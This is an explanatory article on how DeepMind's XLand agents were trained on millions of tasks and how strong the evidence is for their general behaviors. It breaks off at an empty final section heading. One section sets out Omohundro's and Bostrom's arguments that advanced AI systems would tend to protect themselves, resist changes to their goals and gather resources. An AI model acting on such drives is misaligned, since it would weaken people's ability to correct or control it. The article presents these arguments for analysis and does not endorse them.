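# General-purpose behaviors in reinforcement learning agents trained on many tasks

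## What is open-ended multi-task training, and what does it mean to cache a useful means?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring a numerical reward. These programs have mostly learned one task at a time, such as a board game. In open-ended multi-task training, researchers train one program on a very large and changing set of tasks, hoping that it will also handle tasks it wasn't trained on. Some of these programs show general behaviors that help with many tasks, such as trying things until something works. The best-known report, *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021), describes programs that a team at the London AI laboratory DeepMind trained in a simulated world called XLand.

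Training on many tasks may lead an agent to store generally useful steps in advance, so that it later takes them by something like habit. Alternatively, the agent may work out each time that a step would help with the task at hand. The resulting behavior can look the same from the outside.

### Reinforcement learning in one small example

In a simple reinforcement learning task, a program called the agent steers a figure around a small grid of squares, called the environment. A wall with a locked door divides the grid, with a key on the near side and a coin on the far side. At every time step, the agent receives an observation (the contents of the nearby squares and whether the figure holds the key) and chooses an action (move, pick up, or open). The environment then returns a reward, which is 1 when the figure reaches the coin and 0 otherwise. Each attempt, called an episode, ends when the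 figure reaches the coin or after fifty steps, whichever comes first.

The agent's policy is the learned rule that it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. In current systems, the policy is usually a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. The policy starts out little better than random, and training changes the weights so that actions that led to reward become more likely.

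Many agents also learn a value function, which predicts how much reward will follow from a given situation. Designers usually make later rewards count for less by multiplying them by a discount factor, γ, for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, being one step from the coin is worth 1, two steps away is worth 0.9, and three steps away is worth 0.81. If the figure has the key and is ten steps from the coin, its situation is worth about 0.39. If it stands on the same square without the key, and fetching the key makes the whole trip twenty steps, its situation is worth about 0.14. Picking up the key therefore raises the value, even though it earns no reward itself.

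A common way to learn these numbers is to correct each estimate by means of the next one. After a step from situation s to situation s′, with reward r, the algorithm makes the update

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)],

where V is the current estimate and α is a small number that sets the speed of learning. If all estimates start at zero, the first success changes only the estimate for the square next to the coin. In later episodes the gain creeps backward, through the door and eventually to the key. The learned value of holding the key is thus a forecast of coins. It would be a mistake to read it straight away as a sign that the agent prizes keys.

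### From one task to many

DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), a plain-language account of the XLand work, contrasts that work with AlphaZero, an earlier system that reached champion strength at chess, shogi and Go but had to train separately on each. In multi-task training, the same network trains on different tasks from one episode to the next. The task distribution is the set of these tasks and how often each one occurs. Zero-shot performance is how well the agent then does on a new task without further training.

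An agent with many tasks needs some way to identify the current one. A goal-conditioned agent receives its current goal as part of its input. On the grid, the goal might be to reach the coin in one episode and to stand by the window in the next, so the same view would call for different actions. XLand uses goals of this sort, such as being near a purple cube.

Nobody could build millions of tasks by hand, so designers use procedural generation, in which a program assembles tasks from parts according to rules. The XLand generator, for example, places ready-made blocks of terrain on a rectangular grid, under constraints that keep the playable regions connected.

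Most tasks drawn at random from a huge space teach an agent little, because it either never earns a reward on them or has already mastered them. An automatic curriculum picks training tasks based on the agent's current performance, so that it keeps getting tasks of useful difficulty. The task distribution therefore changes during training, partly in response to the agent's progress.

This training process is called open-ended because it has no final list of tasks and no top score at which learning stops. As the agent improves, the process produces new problems for it. DeepMind calls its own process only potentially open-ended, since it is limited by the network and by what the task space can express. Open-ended training does not require the agent to invent its own goals or play forever, and an XLand episode ends after two simulated minutes.

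### Breadth and recurrence

People who call a training set broad may mean that it has many tasks, or that its goals, worlds or other players vary. DeepMind gives separate counts for some of these. Each agent of the final generation played roughly 700,000 different games (a game being a set of goals, one for each player) in 4,000 different worlds, for a total of 3.4 million different tasks. The task total is the least informative of these figures, because a designer could also reach it with a single goal and 3.4 million floor plans. Other players add another kind of variety, since an opponent who guards the coin changes the problem even if the floor plan stays the same.

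"Breadth" here means how much the tasks vary in their goals, worlds and other players, and the number of tasks is only one part of it. Recurrence is the share of tasks in which the same intermediate step helps. Three invented training sets for the grid agent show how breadth and recurrence can differ.

| Training set | Number of tasks | Different goals | Share of tasks in which the key helps |
|---|---|---|---|
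| Coin always behind a locked door, floor plans vary | 1,000,000 | 1 | 100% |
| Many errands, doors mostly open | 10,000 | 200 | 5% |
| The same errands, doors mostly locked | 10,000 | 200 | 90% |

The million coin hunts are by far the largest set of tasks, and the key helps in every one, but they all have the same goal. The two sets of errands differ only in their locks. An agent trained in the locked house would presumably pick up keys far more readily than one trained in the open house, although its goals were no more varied. So an experimenter who sees more key-collecting after enlarging a training set has not yet shown that breadth is the cause, because the enlargement may also have changed how often keys are useful.

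The features that tasks share matter as much as those that vary, because without shared features no step learned in one task would help in another. Stooke and colleagues report that in XLand the controls stay the same throughout, objects obey similar physics, and the players' gadgets always work the same way.

Recurrence also depends on how specifically one describes a step. "Move" helps in almost every task but is uninteresting, while "pick up the small key left of the door" may help in only one. An automatic curriculum can also change recurrence, because it changes the distribution of tasks. If the agent masters tasks with locked doors early and the curriculum drops them as too easy, the key will help less often than the designer's list of tasks would suggest.

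### Convergent means

A convergent means is an intermediate step that helps with a wide range of goals. The key is a convergent means in the locked house but not in the million coin hunts, where it may help many times but always with the same goal.

The idea comes from arguments about much more powerful machines. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, guard their goals against modification and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives, meaning they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) applies the argument to a robot whose only goal concerns chess. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms, and money would buy it chess books and tutors, so it develops subgoals of getting more of both.

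In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued more generally that some intermediate goals raise the chances of achieving so many final goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His candidates are survival, keeping one's present goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. He disliked the word "drive" for such goals. Filing a tax return is a convergent means for people in modern societies, because failing to file causes trouble that interferes with most other plans, but hardly anyone has a drive to do it.

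Bostrom also qualifies the thesis by noting that a means' usefulness depends on the goal and the situation, which is also true in small simulated worlds. An agent with a reliable expert to consult may gain little from knowledge of its own. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. A step is therefore a convergent means only relative to some range of goals and circumstances. Later researchers have turned this idea into formal measures of how widely useful a situation is.

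Bostrom assumes an agent that works out by reasoning that survival or money would serve its goal, and he expects more intelligent agents to do this more often. Agents trained on many tasks, such as XLand's, might not need that reasoning. An agent that has met ten thousand locked doors might reach for a key without working out why it would help. Bostrom's argument doesn't settle whether training history can replace reasoning in this way, which depends on the difference between caching and planning.

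### Caching and planning

Planning means choosing actions at run time by predicting their consequences for the current goal. A planning agent on the grid picks up the key because it predicts that the key will open the door and let it reach the coin. Caching means storing in the network's weights what to do or what is valuable, so that the agent doesn't have to work it out each time. A caching agent picks up the key because situations like this one have a high stored value or because the policy maps them directly to "pick up". Any planning a trained network may have learned also depends on its weights, so the distinction is whether the weights store this particular answer or a procedure for finding it.

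Neuroscientists distinguished caching from planning in animals before anyone applied the distinction to XLand. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) describes caching as assigning an action or situation a single number that summarizes its long-run value. The number is quick to look up, but it is no longer linked to the particular outcome that produced it, so it doesn't change immediately when that outcome loses its value. Planning, which the paper calls tree search, keeps track of outcomes and adjusts immediately, but it takes more computation, and errors accumulate over a long chain of steps.

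A standard experiment distinguishes the two. Hungry rats learn to press a lever and then enter a food magazine, where they find a pellet. The experimenters then make the pellets less desirable, either by feeding the rats their fill beforehand or by pairing the food with illness. When the rats get the lever back, it delivers nothing, so they cannot learn during the test that pressing leads to food they no longer want. Rats that press less must therefore have connected the lever with the pellet, while rats that press as much as before are acting on a cached value.

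Rats with moderate training press the lever less once the pellets have lost their appeal, whereas rats with extensive training keep pressing. But when the task offers two actions that lead to different rewards, even extensively trained rats remain sensitive to the change. Daw and colleagues explain this by supposing that the brain relies on whichever system is less uncertain. With a second action and reward, the same amount of training provides less experience of each, which hurts the cache more than the planner because caching uses data less efficiently. They reproduced the pattern in a simulation.

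In these rats, a little variety preserved planning, contrary to the simple expectation that variety leads to habit. It is uncertain how far this applies to artificial agents, because the explanation depends on experience being scarce, and a final-generation XLand agent went through 200 billion training steps.

### Three claims about one key

Suppose that researchers train a grid agent on many tasks and then watch it pick up keys. They could be claiming any of the following:

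- The behavior recurs: the agent picks up the key in many different tasks.
- The behavior is cached: the agent picks up the key from a stored disposition, without working out that the key will help.
- The key has intrinsic value for the agent: it values having the key for its own sake, and this persists when the key no longer serves the goal.

The claims grow in what they assert about the agent's workings, and each needs its own evidence.

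Counting is enough to establish that the behavior recurs. The researchers run the agent on tasks it did not train on, with many different goals, and record how often it takes the key. They also need a comparison, such as an agent that acts at random, because an agent wandering around a small grid will bump into keys by accident. Even a high count cannot show whether the agent has cached the behavior or plans it anew in each task. If keys help in most of these tasks, a perfect planner with no habits will also pick them up in most of them.

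Testing for caching requires a case where habit and calculation lead to different actions, as with the rat and its spoiled pellets. On the grid, the experimenter makes the key useless in a way the agent can observe, then looks at its first attempts, before any new learning. For a goal-conditioned agent, a goal on the near side of the wall is a poor test if training included many such goals. The agent may have stored the rule "near-side goal, leave the key", so it could ignore the key without planning. A better test uses a change that never came up in training, such as a hole in the wall right beside the agent. If the agent still makes a long detour for the key, caching is the likely explanation, provided that it goes through such holes when there is no key. If it heads straight for the hole, that is some evidence of planning, though a broader stored rule such as "walk toward visible gaps"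 would have the same effect.

Intrinsic value requires more than a persistent habit. The overtrained rat keeps pressing the lever, but nothing in the experiment suggests that it values lever-pressing. An agent would count as intrinsically valuing the key if it gave up reward to get the key in tasks where its own input makes plain that the key is no help, and if it found unfamiliar ways to get it, such as pushing a box aside when boxes never blocked keys in training. A fixed routine would fail at the box. Intrinsic value also doesn't require the action to be cached, since an agent could value keys and plan carefully how to get them.

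Bostrom observes that humans often seem to place final value on staying alive, meaning that they value it for its own sake. An artificial agent might place no final value on survival and still act to stay in existence, because it can do more for its goal if it is around later. Both would avoid danger in ordinary circumstances, so their ordinary behavior is little evidence of whether they value survival for its own sake or only as a means.

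The boundary between caching and intrinsic value is not perfectly sharp. An agent might plan a few steps ahead and aim for whatever situation has the highest stored value. If "holding the key" has a high stored value from training, this agent will pursue keys flexibly and around new obstacles, even though that value began as a forecast of coins. Further training on tasks where keys are useless should correct the forecast, but researchers usually test an agent with its weights frozen, so the forecast stays uncorrected. During such a test, an outdated forecast could produce exactly the same behavior as intrinsically valuing keys.

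## How was DeepMind's XLand agent trained?

An agent could learn to try things out until something works because it practiced on many varied tasks in which experimenting helps, or because its designers directly rewarded something close to experimenting. The XLand agents' training included some of both, so what we can conclude from their behavior depends on the details of that training.

DeepMind published the study on July 27, 2021, and later work has built on the idea. The company's Adaptive Agents Team described a successor in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses XLand-MiniGrid, a gridworld version that can run thousands of environments at once on one graphics chip.

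### Worlds, games and co-players

An XLand task consists of a world, a game and the co-players. The world is the starting layout of the terrain, which has several levels, the movable objects, and up to three players. The objects are cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs, each in black, purple or yellow. Every player carries one of two gadgets. The freeze gadget holds an object still for five seconds. The tagging gadget removes an object or another player for three seconds, after which it reappears where it started.

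The game gives each player a goal. The co-players are the policies that control the other players, ranging from one that never moves to fully trained agents. Changing any of these parts can change what the agent should do. Suppose its goal is to hold a purple sphere or a yellow one. In an open room, the agent should walk to the nearer sphere. If a co-player carries the purple one away, the agent should go for the yellow one. If the co-player tags everyone on sight, the agent may do best to stay hidden or to tag first.

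To choose which generated worlds to use, the researchers trained a separate agent on one simple goal, getting near a particular yellow object, and kept altering the worlds it trained on. They added an altered world to the collection if that agent scored at least once in 100 attempts but in fewer than half of them. As the agent improved, the worlds came to have longer paths, more forks and better-hidden targets. The researchers also adjusted the games, because goals drawn at random almost never produce a fully competitive game, in which no two players can earn reward at the same moment. They used a search procedure to edit the goals until the games covered the range from full cooperation to full conflict.

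### From a goal to a reward

Goals in XLand use four relations: near (within one meter), on (touching a floor of a given color), see and hold. Applying these to the players, objects and floors gives 212 basic statements, such as "I am holding the purple sphere". A goal can also require that a statement be false. Statements joined by "and" form a goal option, and options joined by "or" form the goal. In the study, each goal had at most three options, with at most three statements in each.

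Take a goal with two goal options: hold the purple sphere while near the yellow cube, or have the black pyramid on the orange floor while the opponent does not see the agent. The reward in state s is

r(s) = max over goal options i of [ min over statements j in option i of φᵢⱼ(s) ],

where φᵢⱼ is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The minimum makes a goal option fail if any of its statements fails, and the maximum makes the goal succeed if any goal option does.

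| Situation | Sphere and cube | Pyramid and hiding | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent holds the sphere, far from the cube; pyramid on another floor | min(1, 0) = 0 | min(0, 0) = 0 | 0 |
| Agent carries the sphere to the cube | min(1, 1) = 1 | min(0, 0) = 0 | 1 |
| Agent drops the sphere beside the cube | min(0, 1) = 0 | min(0, 0) = 0 | 0 |
| Pyramid lies on the orange floor, agent out of sight | min(0, 0) = 0 | min(1, 1) = 1 | 1 |

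The environment computes this reward at each of an episode's 900 steps. An agent that satisfies its goal from step 201 to the end scores 700. The reward therefore favors agents that satisfy the goal early and then avoid disturbing the result.

### What the agent observes and how its network uses the goal

At each step the agent receives a small color image from its own viewpoint, readings about its motion and whatever it is holding, its previous action, and its own goal in coded form. It does not receive the other players' goals or its own reward, which is used only to update its weights, so it has to judge from the images whether it has succeeded. In XLand-MiniGrid, by contrast, the agent does not know the goal or the rules in advance and must infer them from the objects it sees and what happens when it acts on them, according to *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement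 Learning*.

The researchers trained part of the XLand agent's network to predict which of the statements in the goal are currently true, correcting its predictions against the simulator's record. This directly taught the agent to recognize the conditions that make up success.

Stooke and colleagues also designed the network to handle goals with several options, and they call this design a goal-attentive agent. A memory component first summarizes what the agent has observed so far, without using the goal. The network then uses the goal to pick out the relevant parts of this summary. It does this once for the whole goal and once for each option, and each time it estimates how much reward the agent would get by pursuing only that goal or option until the end of the episode.

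Suppose these estimates are 400 for the sphere and cube and 250 for the pyramid. To a perfect player the whole goal must be worth at least 400, because an extra way to succeed can always be ignored. In symbols,

V\*(g) ≥ maxᵢ V\*(gᵢ),

where V\* is the value under the best possible policy, g is the goal and gᵢ is one of its goal options. The network builds this in by giving most weight to the version of its internal state that has the highest estimate, and training pushes the estimate for the whole goal up to match. If the agent then catches sight of the pyramid close by, the second estimate may jump and the agent may change course. The ability to switch between goal options was therefore partly the designers' work, and varied training did not have to produce it alone.

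### Choosing tasks of useful difficulty

Dynamic task generation, XLand's automatic curriculum, tests each candidate task before the agent trains on it. The agent plays the task ten times, and so does a control policy that acts at random. The task enters training only if it meets three conditions, which Stooke and colleagues illustrate with sample thresholds:

- The agent rarely scores high. With a limit of 450, a single better attempt out of the ten could rule the task out as too easy.
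- The agent reliably beats random play. The rule might demand a lead of more than two points in all ten attempts, since otherwise the task is probably too hard to learn from.
- Random play scores badly, for example below five points on average.

The requirement that random play do badly probably affects which kinds of task recur in training. The goal "Do not hold the black cube" is already met at the start of most episodes and stays met under almost any behavior, so a strict threshold would exclude it. The remaining tasks tend to require the agent to change something, if only its own position. The selected tasks also shifted in this direction in later generations, with more statements having to change from their starting values before the agent got any reward. Opponents also became stronger, games more competitive and goal options fewer, and nobody set any of these trends by hand.

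The best thresholds may differ between early and late training, so the researchers adjust them with population-based training. This method trains several agents in parallel, each with its own thresholds, and compares them every 100 million steps on a separate set of validation tasks. When one agent does at least as well as another on both its weak games and its typical ones, and clearly better overall, its weights, thresholds and current tasks replace the other agent's. An agent that excels at half of the games and fails at the rest therefore cannot replace one that is competent at all of them. After copying, the method makes small random changes to some of the thresholds, for instance by multiplying or dividing them by 1.2.

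### Five generations

The researchers repeated this process five times, each time with a new population of networks. From the second generation on, new agents began by imitating the previous generation's best agent, a technique called distillation. For the first four billion steps, training penalized them for choosing actions with different probabilities from that agent's. The best agent of each generation also joined the pool of co-players, so later agents met stronger opponents.

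| Generation | What the agents earned reward for | Teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Self reward-play | None |
| 2 | Self reward-play | Best of generation 1 |
| 3 | Satisfying the goal | Best of generation 2 |
| 4 | Satisfying the goal | Best of generation 3 |
| 5 | Satisfying the goal | Best of generation 4 |

Self reward-play pays the agent for satisfying its goal, then for undoing it, then for satisfying it again. The researchers introduced it because ordinary reward discouraged young agents from exploring. An agent that cannot observe its reward may already be earning it without being able to tell, so every object it moves could turn a 1 into a 0. Standing still is then safer than experimenting. Under self reward-play, the reward at step t is instead

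|rₜ − rₜ₋₁|,

where r is the ordinary reward. The result is 1 whenever the goal changes from unsatisfied to satisfied or back, and 0 otherwise. Two invented six-step episodes, both starting from an unsatisfied goal, show how this reverses the incentive.

| Behavior | Ordinary reward by step | Ordinary total | Self reward-play total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfy the goal and keep it satisfied | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 1 |
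| Keep satisfying and undoing it | 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 4 |

The researchers set the discount factor to zero at every change, so rewards after the next change did not count toward the value of the current situation. The agent therefore learned to maximize reward only up to the next change, rather than the total over the whole episode.

Self reward-play directly rewards an agent for changing its environment, but only when the change makes the goal true or false, so pushing an irrelevant cube around earns no reward. An agent that has not yet found the right change still has an incentive to keep trying others, and this trial and error is similar to the experimentation that DeepMind later reported in its final agents.

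The distillation method favored passing on this searching, because students imitated their teacher only at steps that followed an unrewarded step. While the ordinary reward is 0, a teacher trained on self reward-play tries to satisfy the goal, as an ordinary agent should. Once the reward is 1, the teacher tries to undo its success, which the students did not have to copy. Stooke and colleagues say they wanted the teacher to help students explore, rather than have students replicate it.

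The final agents' tendency to rearrange objects may therefore come from an objective that rewarded it. That objective doesn't fully explain the tendency, because the last generation spent far longer training on ordinary reward than imitating its teacher, and a habit that reduced reward would have had time to fade. But it remains a possible source of the tendency, alongside the variety of the tasks.

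### How much training, and how well the agents did

Each final agent trained on 3.4 million tasks, built from roughly 700,000 games and 4,000 worlds. On average, each game appeared in about five tasks and each world in about 850, so the agents met new goals far more often than new worlds. The 200 billion steps DeepMind reported would make about 220 million full-length episodes, or about 65 per task and more than 800 years of simulated play. The training set was still a tiny sample of what XLand can express, since there are more than 10¹⁸ possible goals with three options of three statements each.

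The researchers tested the agents on 1,678 combinations of a world and a game, each with seven different co-players. None of the worlds appeared in training, and neither did any of the games, even in a version with the object colors swapped. But the test games came from the same kind of generator as the training games and used the same relations and object types, so the results show how well the agents handled new combinations of familiar parts.

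Raw scores from different tasks are hard to compare, because 50 points may be excellent in one task and poor in another. Stooke and colleagues therefore divide an agent's score by the best score that a mixture of previously trained agents achieves with the same goal. A result above 100% means the agent outperformed that mixture, but it may still have played imperfectly.

| Measure on the test set | What it means | After generation 2 | Final agent |
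|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | Share of tasks in which the agent earns any reward | 91% | 95% |
| 10th percentile | Normalized score that it equals or exceeds in about nine games out of ten | 23% | 82% |
| Median | Normalized score that it equals or exceeds in half of the games | 79% | 112% |

Participation requires only one rewarded step out of 900. The remaining 5% of tasks were impossible even for a human, mostly because they required the agent to make another player hold something or stand on a particular floor. The gain at the 10th percentile is more impressive. The second-generation agents scored something almost everywhere but did badly in many games, as expected from an objective that rewarded them for undoing their successes. Three generations of training with ordinary reward then made the agents competent across a wide range of games.

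The researchers also wrote 42 tasks by hand, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag. The final agent averaged 585 out of a possible 900 points on these tasks. They then trained it on a selection of them for another 100 million steps, which took about 30 minutes. Its average on the selected tasks rose from 39% of the maximum score to 77%, while an agent trained from scratch for the same number of steps averaged 9% and scored nothing on most of them. Something in the trained weights was clearly reusable, but the improvement could have come from useful habits, from basic skills such as recognizing a cube or walking up a ramp, or from both.

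### What happened when the researchers removed parts

Stooke and colleagues ran ablations, experiments in which they removed parts of the method and trained again, to find out which parts mattered. They measured early training by participation, which reached 84% after 16 billion steps with the full method. They then removed dynamic task generation, the zero discount at each change, and self reward-play, one after another without restoring any, and participation dropped by a large amount each time. With all three gone, the agent learned no meaningful policy, so in this setting reinforcement learning on a vast set of tasks was not enough to get learning started.

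For later training, the researchers used a setup like the third generation's, with a teacher trained on self reward-play, and measured 10th-percentile performance after 20 billion steps. Replacing population-based training with eight separate agents on fixed settings reduced the best agent's performance by about 20%. Also replacing the goal-attentive network with a simpler one lowered it by about another 30%. Removing dynamic task generation reduced it by about 65%. The researchers say they did this while "keeping other aspects constant", so it is unclear whether they removed it from the full system or from the version already missing the other two components. The three figures therefore can't be compared as the effects of removing each component alone.

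DeepMind also kept training the fourth generation while it trained the fifth. The fifth overtook the fourth even at equal training time, so starting a new agent from a teacher had a benefit beyond the extra training time. These experiments varied how the agents learn and which tasks the curriculum selects, but none reduced the range of goals while keeping everything else fixed.

### What every task had in common

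The regularities of XLand limit which intermediate steps could help again and again. Beyond the constant physics, controls and gadgets, the training tasks shared these features:

- Goals refer to only nine kinds of movable object. Slabs lie around in the worlds, but no goal ever mentions one.
- The agent can get from any place in the playable area to any other. Ramps lead to every upper floor it might need, and there are no pits or other places that it could enter and not leave.
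- Tagged players and objects return after three seconds, so a tag never removes anything for good.
- The goal has the same logical form in every task and stays the same throughout an episode.
- An episode always lasts 900 steps, and nothing that the agent gathers carries over to the next one.

Under these conditions, searching for a named object, carrying it somewhere, checking how things are arranged and rearranging them could all help with many different goals. Tagging a rival who holds a needed object would help in many competitive games, and avoiding a rival's tag would save the agent a few seconds and a walk back from the starting point.

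XLand's training had only faint counterparts to the instrumental goals that Omohundro and Bostrom described. An agent could not prolong its existence, since every episode ended on schedule, and it could not build up resources for later tasks. It also had no occasion to learn caution about irreversible steps. Avoiding traps is useful for almost any goal in a world that contains them, but XLand's training worlds never required it.

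## Which general behaviors did the XLand agent show, and how strong is the evidence for each?

Some behaviors, such as searching for an object, rearranging things and tagging a rival, were repeatedly useful in XLand's training tasks. The final agents seem to use them in tasks they never trained on, but the evidence is stronger for some behaviors than for others. Stooke and colleagues measured a few over many thousands of episodes, illustrated others with a single episode each, and mentioned two only in passing.

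| Behavior | Evidence | Measured rate? |
|---|---|---|
| Rearranging objects until the goal is met | One illustrated episode | No |
| Building a ramp | One illustrated episode and three more video clips | No |
| Switching between goal options | One illustrated episode, with the agent's internal estimates | No |
| Seeking out other players | A remark in the introduction | No |
| Tagging a player who holds a relevant object | A remark in the introduction and one pictured game | No |
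| Hiding, seeking, avoiding conflict, cooperating | Tournaments between 13 versions of the agent | Yes |
| Gathering useful objects in advance | None | No |
| Keeping options open | None | No |

The researchers chose the illustrated episodes because they found them interesting. They don't say how many other episodes they watched or how often the same behaviors appeared in them, so readers can't estimate how frequent the behaviors are. DeepMind writes that the behaviors "often appear to be accidental" but occur consistently, again without giving rates. At best, this evidence can show that a behavior recurs across tasks, not that the agent has cached it or values it for its own sake.

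### Reshuffling three cubes

The best-known episode takes place in a big open room containing little besides three cubes within the agent's reach. The agent's goal has a single option with three statements: the black cube is near the purple cube, the yellow cube is near the purple cube, and the black and yellow cubes are not near each other. Pushing all three cubes into a heap therefore fails. One solution is to put them in a row with the purple cube in the middle.

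The agent starts by bringing the cubes together. About ten seconds in, it looks at the result, in which black and yellow are too close, and begins to move the cubes again. It continues for a few dozen seconds. At around 50 seconds, it reaches by chance an arrangement that satisfies the goal, looks at the cubes once more and stops moving them. An episode lasts 120 seconds, so the agent earns about 525 of the 900 possible points if the arrangement holds until the end.

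The puzzle's three statements can be true or false in eight combinations, one of which earns reward. Stooke and colleagues point out that far fewer than one in eight of the possible physical arrangements earn reward, which makes the puzzle harder than it sounds. They hypothesize that the agent is confused at first and that, when it can't work out a new task, its general fallback may be to experiment with the objects and check by eye whether it has succeeded. They think this behavior may result from open-ended training.

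An agent would also produce this episode if it only kept moving the objects that the goal mentions and recognized when the goal was met. The researchers trained the recognition directly, and self reward-play had rewarded earlier generations for something similar to moving these objects. An agent with only these two abilities would shuffle the cubes more or less at random and stop at the first success. This trial and error would help with many goals, but the agent would learn nothing from its failed attempts. If it did learn from them, it should repeat failed arrangements less often as the episode goes on, but the researchers did not check this. Alternatively, the agent may have been trying to build the right row from the start and kept missing because it handles cubes clumsily.

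The most informative part of the episode is the end, when the agent stopped with the cubes in the right row even though it doesn't observe its reward. An agent that moved objects indiscriminately would have carried on and spoiled the arrangement. However, the researchers note that the agent's internal state and its estimate of future reward still did not look like those of an agent that had succeeded, which makes it harder to be sure that it stopped because it recognized success. A simple control would be to start some episodes with the cubes already in the right row and see whether the agent leaves them alone.

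Another hand-written task gives some evidence that the agent stops when it has a lasting success. A sphere starts at the top of a slope, and the agent earns reward as long as the sphere is off the bottom floor and the agent is not holding it. The fourth-generation agent lifts the sphere and drops it, collecting a little reward during each fall. The final agent throws the sphere up the slope and blocks its way down. Stooke and colleagues say that the final agent often pins the sphere against a wall with its body and then earns reward for the rest of the episode without moving. They don't give a frequency, but "often" implies that this happened in more than one episode.

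### An improvised ramp

In the second illustrated episode, the agent must get near a purple pyramid on an upper floor that no ramp leads to, a situation it never encountered in training.

The agent first moves around the block that holds up the floor, as if looking for a ramp, and then throws objects around. About five seconds in, a slab lands with one end on the upper floor, and the agent freezes it there with its gadget. A moment later the agent has the pyramid and the tilted slab in view, and its estimate of future reward rises sharply. It then walks up the slab to the pyramid.

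The researchers offer two explanations for the throwing. The agent may be looking for a ramp hidden under the objects, or it may have a general habit of increasing the entropy (roughly, the disorder) of its surroundings when it does not know what to do. They are more confident about the end of the episode, where they say the rise in the estimate suggests the agent understands that it has found a solution.

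On either reading of the throwing, the agent did not set out to build a ramp. The order of events also counts against a plan. If the agent had frozen the slab because it foresaw walking up it, the estimate should have risen before or during the freeze, but the researchers describe it rising afterward. This isn't conclusive, since the estimate is only one output of the network and might lag behind whatever guides the agent's actions. But a more modest account fits the episode well. In this account, the agent threw objects around, used its gadget on one of them, and then saw something that looked like a ramp. It walked up because ramps were the standard way up in training.

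The throwing itself may be the more general behavior. No XLand goal mentions slabs, so training never rewarded the agent for bringing a slab to a named place. If the agent throws slabs as readily as cubes when it gets stuck, its habit of moving things extends beyond the objects its goal mentions. One episode can't establish that, but it would be easy to count the throws of each object over many episodes.

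DeepMind shows three more clips in which agents use objects to reach the same pyramid in different ways, so the success was not unique. It calls these "glimpses of tool use" and also says that agents use objects to block other players' view, but the paper has no case study of that. The published results on ramps are somewhat confusing. Stooke and colleagues list whether the agent ever earned a reward on each of their 42 hand-written tasks. The list appears to count a task where agents use objects to climb to a higher floor as a failure. It also appears to count the easier of two tasks with a gap in the floor as a success, although the main text says that agents fail the gap tasks. Someone may have swapped the two entries by mistake.

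The agent fails other hand-written tasks that require several ramps, one for each of several floors. An agent that understood how to make a ramp might be expected to make a second one at least occasionally, although the longer task also leaves more room for mistakes. If the agent makes ramps mostly by luck, it would usually fail these tasks. Suppose, for illustration, that throwing objects around produces a usable ramp in one episode out of five. If each ramp is an independent accident, two would appear in about one episode out of 25, and three in about one out of 125.

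### Switching between goal options

In the third illustrated episode, the agent's goal has three options, each consisting of one statement. One option is to have the black pyramid on the orange floor, and another is to have it near the yellow sphere. At the start, the agent can see the pyramid and the orange floor but not the sphere, which is behind the agent. It picks up the pyramid and looks for a way to the orange floor. About two and a half seconds in, it glimpses the sphere, and its estimate for the sphere option jumps. The agent gives up on the orange floor, puts the pyramid down beside the sphere and keeps both objects in view.

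Stooke and colleagues take this as a hint of intentional decisions about which option to pursue. Their evidence is better here than for the ramp, because they recorded a separate estimate for each option and the agent changed course when the estimates changed. But they had built the network to do this, so the episode mainly confirms that their design worked. It does not show whether an ordinary network would learn the same flexibility from varied training.

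The agent could also have made this switch without any general strategy. Switching at every glimpse of a relevant object would have worked in the illustrated episode, because the sphere turned out to be easy to reach and the agent was already holding the object it needed. An experimenter could test how well the agent chooses between options by varying the distances in many otherwise identical worlds and checking whether it switches at about the point where the new option becomes quicker. An agent that switched at every glimpse would do badly on this test.

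### Seeking out and tagging other players

In their introduction, Stooke and colleagues describe two behaviors toward other players as generally useful and not tuned to one task. The agent seeks out another player to find out what that player is doing, whatever the goal. It also tags a player who holds an object related to its own goal, whatever that player intends. They report no test devoted to either behavior.

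Both claims are plausible given how XLand works. The agent can't see other players' goals, so it can only infer them by watching the players. Tagging a player can free an object that the player is holding. Tagging the holder without first working out its goal would save time, but would sometimes remove a harmless or even helpful player.

The agent may look for other players because many of its goals require it, rather than from a wider interest in information. Of the 212 basic statements that goals can use, 44 mention the opponent, such as "the opponent is holding the yellow cube" or "I see the opponent". A goal can contain up to nine statements, so a large share of goals probably depend on where the opponent is or what it is doing. In those games the agent has to find the opponent to satisfy the goal, or at least to tell whether the goal is satisfied. An experimenter could test this explanation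 by measuring how long the agent keeps the other player in view when the goal never mentions the opponent, and comparing the result with that of an agent that moves at random.

The hand-written tasks don't supply the missing evidence. As the seeker in hide and seek, the final agent follows the other player closely and rarely loses sight of it, whereas the fourth-generation agent stands still as soon as it sees the player and does not anticipate its movements. But the seeker's only goal is to see the other player. Several other tasks reward an agent for keeping its rivals off the floor. The tagging gadget does this directly, so success in these tasks shows only that the agent can use the gadget.

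The paper illustrates one case of an agent tagging a player who holds a relevant object. In a game of capture the flag, with cubes for flags, an agent brings its opponent's cube back to its own base. The opponent, controlled by another agent, then tags the first agent and takes the cube. The tagged player was a rival, so the episode doesn't show that agents tag holders regardless of what the holder intends. Testing that would require comparing how often the agent tags players holding relevant objects, irrelevant objects and nothing. Without this comparison, an agent that tags anyone it meets would look just as purposeful.

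### Tournaments between versions of the agent

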